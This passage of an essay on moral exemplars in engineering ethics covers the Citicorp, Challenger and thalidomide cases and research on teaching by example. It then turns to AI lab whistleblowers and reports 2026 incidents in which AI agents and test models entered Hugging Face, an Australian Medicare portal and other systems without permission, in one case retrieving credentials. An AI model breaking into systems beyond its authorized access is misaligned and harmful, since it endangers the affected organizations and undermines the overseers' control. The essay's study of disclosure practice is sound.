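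Huff led a study like Colby and Damon's, but of computing professionals. He worked with Laura Barnard, one of his student collaborators, and others, and describes the study in *Good Computing* (2008), slides for the National Academy of Engineering. In November 2002 seven experts in computer ethics agreed on criteria for nominees, including a lasting commitment to ethical principles and a willingness to risk their own interests for those principles. The experts and the early interviewees nominated 63 people in Britain, Scandinavia and the Netherlands. The researchers contacted 35 of them and interviewed 24. Each interview lasted about three hours, and each person told between 19 and 30 stories about their working life. The interviewees also took a personality test.

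Huff and Rogerson's *Craft and Reform in Moral Exemplars in Computing* describes two broad patterns in the exemplars' stories, craft and reform. Craftspeople designed systems to meet users' needs, treated obstacles as puzzles, and were mostly cheerful about their work. Reformers wanted to change the industry or society, saw obstacles as opposition, and tended to feel less effective. Many people combined the two. LeMessurier's repair reads like a craftsman's story and Boisjoly's account like a reformer's. But LeMessurier faced mostly technical obstacles, while Boisjoly faced people who opposed him, so the tone of their stories may reflect what happened to them as much as what they were like.

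Huff's team built a model with four parts:

- **Personality**, which is fairly stable and hard to change.
- **Moral commitment**, meaning how far a person's values are part of who they think they are and what they set out to do.
- **Surroundings**, which Huff calls moral ecology: the values and procedures of a workplace, profession or country. People can join them, leave them and sometimes change them.
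- **Skill**, both social and technical, such as seeing a problem from a user's point of view or planning how to get a solution adopted.

In this model no single part is enough. Commitment may achieve little without skill, and skill won't help someone who doesn't want to use it. The model seems to suit LeMessurier, who had a remedy ready because he spent a weekend devising it. Some of the seven conditions were therefore partly his own work. The same goes for Kelsey, whose training in pharmacology helped her see how weak Merrell's evidence was.

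Huff and Furchert (2014) report in *Toward a Pedagogy of Ethical Practice* that none of the 24 interviewees mentioned a code of ethics, even when asked about principles, although some had helped to write one. Huff and Furchert think that long practice had made the principles automatic. That is possible, but people who had never found the codes useful would also not have mentioned them.

### What the interviews cannot tell us

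Neither study included interviews with a comparison group, so neither can show that the qualities it found are unusual. Even if all 23 of Colby and Damon's exemplars had a strong sense of purpose, ordinary people of the same age and background might have one too. Some of the results also follow from the selection criteria. Colby and Damon chose people partly for their humility, so it is unsurprising that they found them humble. Huff's panel dropped that criterion, which makes it somewhat more interesting that none of his 24 exemplars thought themselves morally extraordinary.

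Huff's interviewees scored above national norms on extraversion, agreeableness and openness to experience, and below them on neuroticism. But the norms cover the whole population, and a comparison with other computing professionals who had similar careers would be more relevant. People who agree to a three-hour interview about themselves may also be more extraverted than those who decline.

Within the group, extraverts were more likely to be reformers, with a correlation of 0.45 in a sample of 24. That accounts for about a fifth of the variation. Huff also found that people who used more social and technical skill were more effective, but he measured both from the stories they told about themselves.

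The selection was also not fully independent. Huff's slides list Simon Rogerson as a member of the expert panel, a collaborator on the project and one of the exemplars. Any panel member could have a nominee's name removed, but this happened only once.

Huff and Rogerson draw one conclusion that their method can't support. They found about equal numbers of exemplars in universities and industry, and take this to suggest that pressure in either sector "does not drive out or constrict" people who want to be principled. But the panel nominated people who had become known for their principles. A programmer who objected, lost her job and left computing would have been unlikely to come to the panel's attention.

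Other researchers have used comparison groups. Matsuba's *Caring for their community* compared 40 young adults whom health, social and religious organizations had nominated as moral exemplars with 40 others of matching age, gender, education and ethnicity. Walker (2023) describes a study of people who had won a Canadian award for caring, each matched with someone from the general community. Comparison groups are an improvement, but these studies matched the people and not the situations they faced. To find out what was special about LeMessurier, we would need to compare him with engineers who discovered a similar flaw in a finished building and kept quiet, and they are unlikely to volunteer for a study.

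### The case against character

Some philosophers, known as situationists, think it is a mistake to look for the answer in character, because differences in how people behave depend more on their circumstances. Kohler (2021) explains that Gilbert Harman based his version of this view on what psychologists call the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining events by people's characters when their situation is a better explanation. On this view, we are too quick to accept explanations like "LeMessurier reported the flaw because he was honest."

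John Doris made a similar argument in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (1998) and at greater length in *Lack of Character* (Doris, 2002). Situationists rely on experiments in which trivial changes have large effects. In one from 1973, the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students to another building at Princeton, past a man slumped in a doorway. Only 10% of the students they had told to hurry offered help, compared with 63% of those with time to spare.

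Doris argues that people with a robust character are much rarer than we think, though he doesn't claim that nobody has one, according to a review of his book *Lack of Character* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. In his view, most of us have narrower traits. The philosopher Webber gives the example of someone who is courageous when sailing in rough weather with friends but not with new acquaintances.

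The engineers fit this description well. On 8 August 1978 LeMessurier told ten city officials the whole truth about his tower. Within ten days a trade magazine reported his assurance that the tower had more than enough structural support. Boisjoly argued with his own executives when they had nearly stopped listening, but then said nothing when NASA asked on an open line whether anybody disagreed. Someone who saw only the second half of either story would not think of these men as models of honesty or courage.

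Defenders of virtue ethics, the tradition that puts good character at the center of morality, reply that the experiments test the wrong thing. In *Errors about errors* (2002), Gopal Sreenivasan accepts the experimental data but argues that the situations don't adequately test a character trait. Rachana Kamtekar argues in *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character* (2004) that the experiments test for fixed habits of acting in a stereotyped way, isolated from how people reason, whereas in the virtue tradition character includes a person's reasoning.

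In light of Kamtekar's point, LeMessurier's reasons may have been consistent even though his behavior was not. He thought that people who could do something about the danger needed the truth, and that it would only frighten everyone else. This policy was consistent but bad, so the better criticism may be that he had poor judgment, not that he lacked character.

Psychologists had already been through much of this argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character*, many had left the situationist movement by the 1980s, and very few today would accept its strongest claims. In *A (New) New Science for Moral Education* (2014), Damon objects to the emphasis on emotion and social pressure in recent moral psychology, which he says neglects the power of ideals to motivate people.

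The weaker claim, that circumstances matter more than we usually suppose, still seems right, and it helps explain these cases. But people in much the same circumstances also acted differently. On the night before the launch, Boisjoly and Thompson got up to argue with the executives after the line went quiet, while others in the room did not. At the FDA, Kelsey worked under the same deadlines and the same law as the reviewers who, in Murray's experience, passed nearly everything. She also held out for more than fourteen months, which is better evidence of a stable trait than behavior on one afternoon. We know too little about the people who acted otherwise to tell how much character contributed.

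### The cases that nobody teaches

The table has five columns, but Boisjoly and McDonald were in the same dispute, so it covers only four events. Seven conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, so we can't tell from four events how much each condition matters, and several explanations will fit them equally well.

These cases can rule some things out. LeMessurier succeeded without formal power to stop anything, so such power isn't always necessary. *Challenger* shows that having an easy and obvious remedy isn't enough. Kelsey shows that a reviewer can prevent a disaster without knowing what it will be, as long as she doesn't have to prove the danger. These conclusions are modest, but one good example is enough to support each.

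The cases are also a very odd sample. Engineers who resisted and lost are fairly easy to find, partly because professional societies gave them prizes. In 1978, an IEEE society gave the three BART engineers its first award for service in the public interest (Unger, *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*). According to the Online Ethics Center, Inez Austin refused in June 1990 to approve pumping radioactive waste from an aging tank at Hanford, and the harassment that followed wrecked her career. The American Association for the Advancement of Science praised her stand. *Judges Versus Engineers* (Unger, 2003) describes David Monts, an electrical engineer who lost his job for exposing safety risks and code violations that upper management had ordered.

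There is no such collection of self-disclosure cases. LeMessurier's is almost the only one that engineering courses teach, and it ended about as well as it could have. An engineer who reported his own error and went bankrupt would have little reason to tell a journalist about it, and his case would make a much less encouraging lesson. If students hear only about LeMessurier, they may conclude that owning up is safer than it is. Vaught's trial suggests the opposite, but she became famous because the state prosecuted her, so her case doesn't show what usually happens either.

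The most common outcome may be a quiet repair, in which an engineer finds a mistake and tells the client, somebody pays for the extra steel, and the public never hears about it. The Citicorp Center repair stayed quiet for seventeen years, and would have remained so if LeMessurier had not started telling the story. Nobody has counted such repairs, so it is unclear whether Robertson was right to doubt that other engineers would do what LeMessurier did, or whether LeMessurier was less exceptional than the textbooks make him.

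Successful resistance is even harder to see, because it prevents the event that would have proved it right. Kelsey became famous only because the drug's effects in other countries showed Americans what they had escaped. If Hardy and Mulloy had accepted Thiokol's first recommendation and *Challenger* had flown safely on a warmer day, nobody would have known that the delay had saved seven lives. Boisjoly would probably have gone back to his tests with a reputation at Marshall for being difficult.

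## Does teaching by example change what people do?

Teachers tell students about LeMessurier and Kelsey in the hope that some of them will behave as well in a similar situation. Psychologists have tested parts of the idea that such examples change behavior, though on undergraduates and schoolchildren, and engineering educators have tried for years to find out what their own courses achieve.

### From admiration to imitation

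In *Moral exemplars in theory and practice* (2013), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that we learn what goodness is by admiring certain people and pointing to them. Her theory starts with these people, whereas most moral theories start with a concept, such as duty or happiness, and define everything else in terms of it.

Linda Zagzebski defines a good person using a method she borrows from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who wanted to explain how people could talk about gold for thousands of years before anyone knew its atomic structure. On their view, gold is whatever is the same element as *that*, where the speaker points at a piece of it. Zagzebski says a good person is likewise a person like *that*. We can point to Confucius or St. Francis before we know what makes them good, and then find out by studying stories about their lives, as scientists learned what gold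 is by observing it. She defines the other moral concepts by pointing too. A virtue is a trait we admire in such a person, and a right act is, roughly, what such a person would think the reasons favored.

Zagzebski's theory connects stories to conduct through admiration. A story makes us admire someone, and we trust that admiration if it survives reflection. Admiration attracts us to the person, so we feel an urge to imitate them. Zagzebski admires Robert Falcon Scott, who died on his expedition to the South Pole. She has no wish to go there, but she would like to be the kind of person who could. She leaves it to psychologists to test whether admiration leads to imitation, and does not claim that they have confirmed it.

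She also answers an old objection. Suppose a man has made two conflicting promises and lied to get out of one of them. He can't ask what an exemplary person would do in his place, because an exemplary person would never have been in that position. The objection is particularly awkward for self-disclosure, since an ideal engineer would have checked the bolts in 1974 and had nothing to confess. She replies that people improve in stages. They should imitate someone who is better than they are but close enough that they can see how to get there, and copy that person's character before particular acts. On this view, a man who made a serious mistake and then reported it may be a more useful model than one who never made any.

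Admiration can also be misplaced. *Review Essay Exemplarist Moral Theory* (2019) discusses the book in which Zagzebski later developed the theory. It lists the fallibility of admiration among the theory's main problems, along with the question of how useful the theory is as a practical guide to moral development. The Citicorp case illustrates this fallibility well, because a generation of teachers admired LeMessurier based on one magazine article. Zagzebski allows for such mistakes and says we can revise our choice of exemplars. Grigoletto (2018) questions whether ordinary people can follow heroes and saints at all.

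### Volunteers in Seoul

Han, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Attainable and Relevant Moral Exemplars Are More Effective than Extraordinary Exemplars*, tested something close to this. They first asked 35 Korean undergraduates how much time they could give to charity. On average, the students said about four hours a week without hesitation and between seven and eight at most. The researchers then collected five true stories from student volunteers and changed only the hours. The volunteers gave at most about three hours a week in the attainable versions and at least about nine in the unattainable ones. For example, a tutor of disadvantaged children might give one hour a week in the first set and fifteen in the second.

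The researchers randomly divided 59 other undergraduates into three groups. One read the attainable stories, another read the unattainable ones, and a control group read ordinary news reports. Six weeks later, 54 of them reported how much they had volunteered in the past month. They had to name the organizations, which the researchers checked.

In the table, *d* is the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations. Psychologists usually call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

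| Comparison | Hours volunteered | Whether they volunteered at all |
|---|---|---|
| Attainable stories and news reports | More with attainable stories (*d* = 0.73) | More with attainable stories, but could be chance |
| Attainable and unattainable stories | More with attainable stories (*d* = 0.65), but could be chance | More with attainable stories |
| Unattainable stories and news reports | Slightly more with unattainable stories (*d* = 0.32), but could be chance | Not reported |

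The second row matters most, and the two measures give different results for it. Han and colleagues attribute the difference to their sample, which was too small to reliably detect anything but large effects. The first row has another weakness, because both groups that read about volunteers also wrote letters urging their friends to volunteer, and the control group did not. Writing such a letter might itself make someone volunteer, whatever story they had read.

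The second experiment took place in a middle school in Seoul, where one teacher taught four classes of fourteen-year-olds for 45 minutes a week over eight weeks. Students in two classes praised and discussed good people they knew, such as relatives, friends and teachers. The other two classes discussed famous figures such as Mother Teresa and Martin Luther King Jr. Of the 111 students, 107 completed both surveys. Twelve weeks after the first survey, those who had discussed people they knew were volunteering more often, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The two groups did not differ in how much they intended to volunteer.

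The result is encouraging but hard to interpret. All students had to take moral education, so there was no class without exemplars, and the data can't show whether the famous figures helped, did nothing or put students off. The volunteering was mostly self-reported. The examples from everyday life also tended to involve donating and volunteering, which is what the survey measured. In the other classes, one group praised a cardinal for his work for democracy and human rights, and students could have learned a lot from his example without volunteering more.

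Han and colleagues suggest that teachers begin with people whom students could easily copy and introduce extraordinary ones, such as Mother Teresa, later, but they haven't tested that order.

Their findings fit Zagzebski's advice to imitate people only somewhat better than oneself. They also fit Pritchard's suspicion of famous cases, though less closely than they seem to. The Denver engineer who changed his mind was working unpaid evenings and weekends on a safety belt, which may well have put him above the nine-hour line in Seoul. A student can also volunteer next week, whereas an engineer may go through a whole career without finding a flaw like Citicorp's, so an effect that lasts twelve weeks is weak evidence of what he will do in his fifties.

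### Why people dislike the one who refused

People do not always admire someone who behaves well. *The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (Monin, Sawyer and Marquez, 2008) reports four studies of how people react to someone who refuses on principle to do what an experimenter asks. In one, participants who had made a speech against their own views disliked a person who had refused to make it, while observers who hadn't been asked to speak preferred the person who refused.

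Another study used a line-up of burglary suspects in which the obvious culprit was the only African American. According to *Do-gooder derogation* (2011), which Monin co-wrote, participants judged someone who had supposedly taken part before them. Observers liked him better if he had refused to choose and called the task offensive than if he had accused the Black suspect. Participants who had first accused the Black suspect themselves preferred the person who had done the same. They disliked the person who refused, apparently because they thought he would look down on them. The dislike was weaker if the researchers gave them a chance to affirm their own worth.

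Han and colleagues cite this work as a reason to be careful with extreme exemplars. It may not support that caution, because declining to pick a suspect out of a line-up is not extreme, and almost anybody could do it. The dislike of people who declined depended on what the person judging them had already done.

This finding is awkward for teaching. Students in an ethics class are uninvolved observers who have not yet signed anything doubtful or kept quiet in a meeting, so they can easily admire Boisjoly. People in mid-career who have done both may react quite differently, and they are the ones who face the decisions. They may find LeMessurier easier to accept than Boisjoly, since he accused only himself, but nobody has compared reactions to the two.

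Monin has applied the idea to whistleblowers, telling Buzzsaw for its article *Do-gooder derogation and the competition to be moral* that someone who speaks up is "implicitly saying to others who did not speak up that they failed" in their duty. Colleagues do not always take it this way, however. Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) call the research on moral objectors in organizations conflicting, because studies of punishment suggest that an objection can win approval by reaffirming the group's shared values.

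### What engineering courses measure

American engineering degrees must cover ethics to be accredited. In 2016 the National Academy of Engineering published short descriptions of 25 programs, courses and activities that it thought exemplary. *A Systematic Review of the 2016 National Academy of Engineering Exemplary Ethics* (Hess, Kerr, Lin et al., 2023) analyzed 24 of them and found that 17 used cases.

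All 24 aimed to make students more aware of ethical problems, and 13 aimed to improve their judgment. Only three aimed to strengthen students' motivation or commitment to act well, which is what exemplars are supposed to do. To assess the results, 19 used ordinary assignments and 15 asked students to reflect on what they had learned or on the course. Only two used an established psychological test, and both tests measured ethical reasoning.

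Eight of the 24 programs tracked what Hess and colleagues call distal outcomes, meaning later results such as graduation rates, course enrollment, awards, a licensing exam, and alumni who mentor others or teach ethics. None of these examples is about what an engineer did at work when something went wrong. The program descriptions were only two pages long, so some programs may have done more than they reported, but a program that had followed its graduates' conduct would probably have mentioned it.

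This gap has practical reasons. Testing students before and after a course can take up to four hours, and in one project that Hess and colleagues describe, the engineering faculty refused to give up that much time. Testing is even harder after graduation. SEFI, the European society for engineering education, acknowledges that the true test of such teaching comes when students are "beyond our reach".

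The tests teachers use give mixed results. According to *Measures of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Undergraduate Engineering Students*, one researcher found modest gains in moral reasoning after students watched a video about an engineering dilemma, while a research group using the same test found no significant difference. Even a clear gain would not show whether people who reason better also act better.

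One recent survey did reach former students. It compared people who took Virginia Tech's graduate course in engineering ethics between 2010 and 2020 with others in the same graduate programs. According to *Association between a graduate-level ethics course and engineering students' priorities, ethical awareness*, those who took the course gave higher priority to dealing with the public their work affected. They also thought a larger share of their peers were unethical, and were more likely to report unethical behavior of their own.

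The last finding could mean that they behaved worse, noticed more, or were more candid, just as a hospital unit may report more errors because its staff are more open about them. The researchers did not measure anybody before the course, and students chose to take it, so the survey can't show that the teaching caused any of these differences.

Newer work tries to measure something closer to commitment. Kim and McOwen (2026) argue in *Development and Validation of Engineering Professional Moral Identity Measure* that teaching has concentrated on reasoning and overlooked whether students see ethical responsibility as part of who they are. They validated an eight-item questionnaire about this with 515 practicing engineers. It may prove useful, but they have not yet shown that any course changes the score. Reports of small errors and near misses might be a better measure, since they are common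 enough to count and closer to what LeMessurier did.

### The engineer alone with his conscience

Some critics think the stories themselves teach the wrong lesson. Louis Bucciarelli, an engineer at MIT, argued in *Ethics and Engineering Education* (2008) that the usual cases show one person choosing between courses of action, and so neglect the social nature of everyday engineering. Eddie Conlon and Henk Zandvoort similarly objected in *Broadening Ethics Teaching in Engineering* (2011) that courses treat engineers as individual agents and ignore the wider context, including the organizations, laws and economic pressures that shape what engineers can do.

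The complaint persists. Martin, Conlon and Bowe (2021), in *A Multi-level Review of Engineering Ethics Education*, argue for teaching that treats engineering as both social and technical. *Emotions in Engineering Ethics Education*, a later systematic review, reports finding surprisingly few social and critical perspectives.

A student who hears only that Kelsey was brave and stubborn will not learn about the sixty-day rule or the burden of proof. Congress changed the sixty-day rule in 1962, but it could not have required reviewers to be stubborn.

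A related worry is that praising heroes shifts responsibility for safety from employers to employees. If the lesson of *Challenger* is that Boisjoly should have spoken up on the open line, safety seems to depend on his courage, and the executives who overruled him get less scrutiny. Employees then have a duty they lack the power to fulfill, and they may lose their jobs for trying, as the three BART engineers did. For a company, a lecture about Boisjoly costs much less than giving engineers the authority to stop a launch.

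Michael Davis, a philosopher at IIT, had replied to earlier critics of this kind in *Engineering Ethics, Individuals, and Organizations* (2006). He agreed that the culture, structure and legal environment of organizations are worth teaching, but he saw little reason to think that courses left them out and no obvious way to decide how much was enough. The Academy's programs give him some support, since 15 of the 24 tied social or ethical issues to technical content, though those issues may not include how a company makes decisions. Huff's model of moral exemplars also includes a person's surroundings, so people who teach with exemplars need not treat character as the only thing that matters.

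The critics seem right about what the popular versions omit, but that is a reason to tell the stories more fully. The sixty-day rule and the second signature at Thiokol are part of the same stories, and they are easier to remember there than in a lecture on organizational theory. The critics have not shown that teaching about organizations changes conduct either, so both sides lack evidence on that point.

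Teachers could also use examples of people who heeded warnings or supported those who raised them. John Reed and Walter Wriston listened to LeMessurier within a day, and Kelsey's superiors kept her on the thalidomide application when Merrell complained. Many engineering students will become managers, as Robert Lund did, and will hear warnings more often than they give them. Teaching these examples would put some of the duty back on employers.

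### Teaching Citicorp with its faults

A fuller Citicorp lesson could begin with the familiar version, in which LeMessurier finds the flaw and tells everyone who can act on it. The teacher would then hand out McNamara's account of what he had known earlier, and the assurance about the tower's strength that LeMessurier gave a trade magazine in August 1978. Students would have to say whether they still admired him, and for what. In Zagzebski's terms, they would find out whether their admiration survives reflection.

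A mock press conference, which alumni of the Virginia Tech course rated highly, would suit the next part. One student could play LeMessurier, and others could play reporters and a secretary from the thirtieth floor. The student playing LeMessurier would have to find words that are true but won't make people flee midtown Manhattan, which is much harder than saying in a seminar that he should have been honest with the public. The class could then read the NSPE board's ruling and decide whether the board asked too much. Finally, they could work out who should have told LeMessurier about the bolts, which depends on how his firm and its partners divided the work.

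There is some reason to expect a story that includes the engineer's faults to work better than a polished one. Amy Olberding, who has written a book about exemplars in the *Analects* of Confucius, says in a comment on *NDPR Review of Amy Olbering's Moral Exemplars in the Analects* that imperfection can encourage admiration and emulation, but she is interpreting a text, not reporting an experiment. Students may also find someone with faults easier to copy. Ease of copying mattered in Han and colleagues' study in Seoul, but they varied the hours their volunteers gave, not the volunteers' honesty.

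The closest experiment is about learning science. In *Even Einstein Struggled* (2016), Xiaodong Lin-Siegler and colleagues found that high school students who read about famous scientists' difficulties did better in science afterwards than students who read only about their achievements. Reading about Einstein's difficulties may help a student persevere, but those difficulties were not moral faults. A student who reads that LeMessurier deceived the newspapers and kept his reputation could learn that deception is acceptable when the cause is good.

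No published experiment seems to have compared a flawed moral exemplar with a polished version of the same person. A teacher with two sections of the same course could run one by giving each section a different version of the Citicorp story, then some weeks later returning a graded assignment with an error in the students' favor to see who reports it.

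## Who in AI labs has disclosed an error or resisted pressure?

In 2026, frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, had errors to report. During tests, their models had entered other organizations' computer systems without permission, and the labs had to decide whom to tell and how soon. Meanwhile, researchers who thought the industry was moving too fast had to decide whether to object, leave or carry on. Individuals gave most of the warnings, while nearly every admission of error came from a company.

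### The people who left

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, left in the spring of 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as its models approached human-level ability. That June he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, with six of them signing anonymously. The group asked the labs not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism, to give staff an anonymous way to reach boards and regulators, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels fail. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that debate was crucial. The letter did not report a particular hazard or a mistake by any of the signers.

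Others left with more general warnings. In January 2025 Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, announced on X that he had left the company and was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development.

Alex Turner came closer to resistance, because he tried to prevent a particular decision. *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarizes his blog post explaining why he left Google DeepMind, where he had worked on AI safety for more than two years. Turner wanted Google to refuse any Pentagon contract that did not rule out killer robots and mass surveillance by AI. Senior managers insisted that Google wouldn't sign such a deal, and by his account they largely ignored his warnings. He sent Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms. It was passed to senior policy staff, who did not address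 it before Google signed.

Turner also asked Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to use his influence. Dean co-signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, but Turner doesn't believe Dean used all his influence inside Google. The Pentagon confirmed the deal in early May 2026. Turner left and published his account on 15 July.

This is only his account, and Google's leaders may have had reasons he doesn't mention. But he objected in writing, before the decision, to people who could have changed it. Much like the BART engineers, he had a serious argument and plenty of sympathetic colleagues (about 600 Google employees reportedly opposed the deal), but no authority over the contract, which didn't need his signature.

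Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving the AI industry. He had previously worked at OpenAI, and he wrote of the two companies that "Neither company is acting responsibly". According to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and neither company immediately responded to requests for comment.

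Jacob Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. But he worried about what it would do as the pressure to win grew. He had been there for only four months. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which draws on *The Wall Street Journal*, adds that he had moved there because of its reputation for safety and thought its efforts were sincere. He had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI more capable than people unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down.

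Coxon was a whistleblower, but he revealed little that was secret. Anthropic's own executives had warned repeatedly about the risks. The new information was that someone inside the company took them seriously enough to quit.

Evan Hubinger, a colleague who stayed at Anthropic and leads its work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote the next day that Coxon was right. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". A week later Kai Chen, OpenAI's new head of alignment research, said the industry had not solved alignment well enough to keep going responsibly at full speed.

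Hubinger's post is closer to self-disclosure than anything the people who left have said, because he was describing the shortcomings of work he was responsible for. But he was describing an unsolved problem rather than a mistake. Unlike LeMessurier, who calculated his one-in-sixteen figure and knew which joints to weld, Hubinger gave a personal estimate and had no repair to propose.

### What leaving can do

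Resigning over a danger fits neither of the two acts, because people who resign are not reporting their own error and their refusal doesn't stop anything. Anthropic could train its next model without Coxon, and Google had already signed when Turner left. Their departures also left each lab with one fewer critic in its meetings.

Resigning frees people to talk, and sometimes others listen. Within days of Coxon's posts, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI said that AI development needed to slow down, according to the Associated Press report *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (KSAT, 2026). We can't tell how much difference he made, because the labs' models had been breaking into other people's systems all summer and executives had called for caution before.

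On 5 October Coxon, Turner and Kokotajlo testified before the New York City Council. Coxon said that on the current path humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI, which could end in human extinction. Turner said that misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, could be a more dangerous adversary than China. Kokotajlo asked for more transparency and a slower pace. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, credited whistleblowers with alerting the world to the dangers of AI and invited other employees to come forward, confidentially if they preferred (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*).

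Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) reports Menin saying that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to appear only after the council threatened to subpoena them. Meta had already accepted, and SpaceXAI didn't come. The four that came stressed their commitment to safety, and Anthropic's representative welcomed "smart regulation".

Menin asked each of them to quantify the risk of a catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said, "I don't know", and added that 1%, 10% and 20% would all be unacceptable. Dwyer said labs should not train models unless they can make an extremely strong case that people can keep the models under control. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". Her irritation is understandable, but the last part of the answer was better than a number would have been, because it puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the law did with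 Merrell in 1960. OpenAI had not met that standard in June, when one of its models was inside an Australian government system without permission.

Like several of the people the engineers spoke to, the council lacked the power to stop the work. It can pass laws for New York City and embarrass executives in public, but it can't stop a lab in California from training a model.

### What the companies admitted

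Most of the labs' errors in 2026 involved AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The table compares three incidents in which agents or models entered systems without permission. The dates for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Those for Anthropic come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The Australian dates come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which uses documents tabled in Australia's parliament.

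| | OpenAI: Hugging Face | Anthropic: three organizations | OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 11–13 July | From April | 18 June |
| When the company knew | 20 July | By 30 July | By 12 August |
| When it told those affected | Hugging Face had already found the attack | Unclear | 10 September |
| When it told the public | Later in July | 30 July | Late September, after the prime minister had |
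| What prompted the disclosure | Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July | Probably OpenAI's announcement about a week earlier | A review that OpenAI began after the Hugging Face attack |
| Did it name its own error? | It admitted that its agents were responsible | Yes, misconfigured tests | Yes, both the breach and the slow response |

In the Hugging Face case, the victim disclosed the incident first. OpenAI could still have kept quiet about whose agents were involved, so its admission had some value, but unlike LeMessurier, it did not know about a danger that nobody else had noticed. Anthropic's position may have been closer to LeMessurier's, since its announcement covered tests going back more than three months. That announcement came so soon after OpenAI's that OpenAI's probably prompted it.

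The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, like Anthropic, disclosed similar incidents months after they happened. The newspaper doesn't list Google among them. Chen also mentions unauthorized access to several US federal agencies. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, so the table covers only a small part of the total.

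### Eighty-four days

The Australian case is worth following closely because OpenAI found it before the victim did.

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and had not given the full safeguards of its public products. While researching government spending on medicines as one of its tasks, the model got into non-public parts of the statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, did not notice.

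OpenAI didn't notice either until it reviewed its old tests after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August, but waited another 29 days to report it. At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, Australian time, the team emailed an address where the public can report security problems. Staff at Services Australia checked that inbox once a day and often found hoaxes in it, so nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. On 15 September they confirmed that the weakness was real and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the incident on 19 September.

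Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public a few days later. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, he also called the way the company had notified his government unacceptable. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* counts 84 days from the breach to the email. OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach for the first 55 days, but the 29-day delay after that is harder to excuse.

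OpenAI said it had spent the delay "validating and investigating the facts". Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, gave the same reason to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had since learned that it was better to tell people something than to wait for the full story.

Checking the facts justifies a short delay. LeMessurier also checked his figures before he told anyone, and he still reached the bank within about ten days. OpenAI took almost three times as long after its team had written the incident down. The portal's weakness was still there when Services Australia tested for it in September, so anyone else who found it before then could have used it.

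The extra month did not produce an accurate account either. OpenAI's email said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces a later statement that the model had retrieved some. Both the email and the statement say it did not see individual patients' records. A warning on 13 August, marked as incomplete, would have been more useful and no less reliable.

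Still, Kwon agreed with a suggestion at the inquiry that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email. The email is therefore the clearest act of self-disclosure in the table, although OpenAI sent it late and to an inbox meant for strangers. The company had found an error that nobody else knew about and told the people who could fix the portal.

The public found out later, and OpenAI was only partly responsible for the delay. On 16 September OpenAI published six reports on its models' misbehavior, none of which mentioned Australia. Two days later the chief information security officer at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI to say nothing publicly without mutual agreement. As at Citicorp Center, the organization with the flawed system and the people responsible for the error both had reasons to keep quiet. The incident stayed secret for about two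 weeks after the notification, and the portal was offline for most of that time.

OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologized on 28 September for the unauthorized access and for the company's handling of it. In Sydney, Kwon opened with another apology. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), he said OpenAI would now notify those affected immediately and was reviewing its tests back to November 2025. That review costs more than $500,000 a day. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same inquiry that his company had looked for similar cases in Australian government systems and found none. He said it would tell the authorities within days if it found one.

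### No deadline for the worst cases

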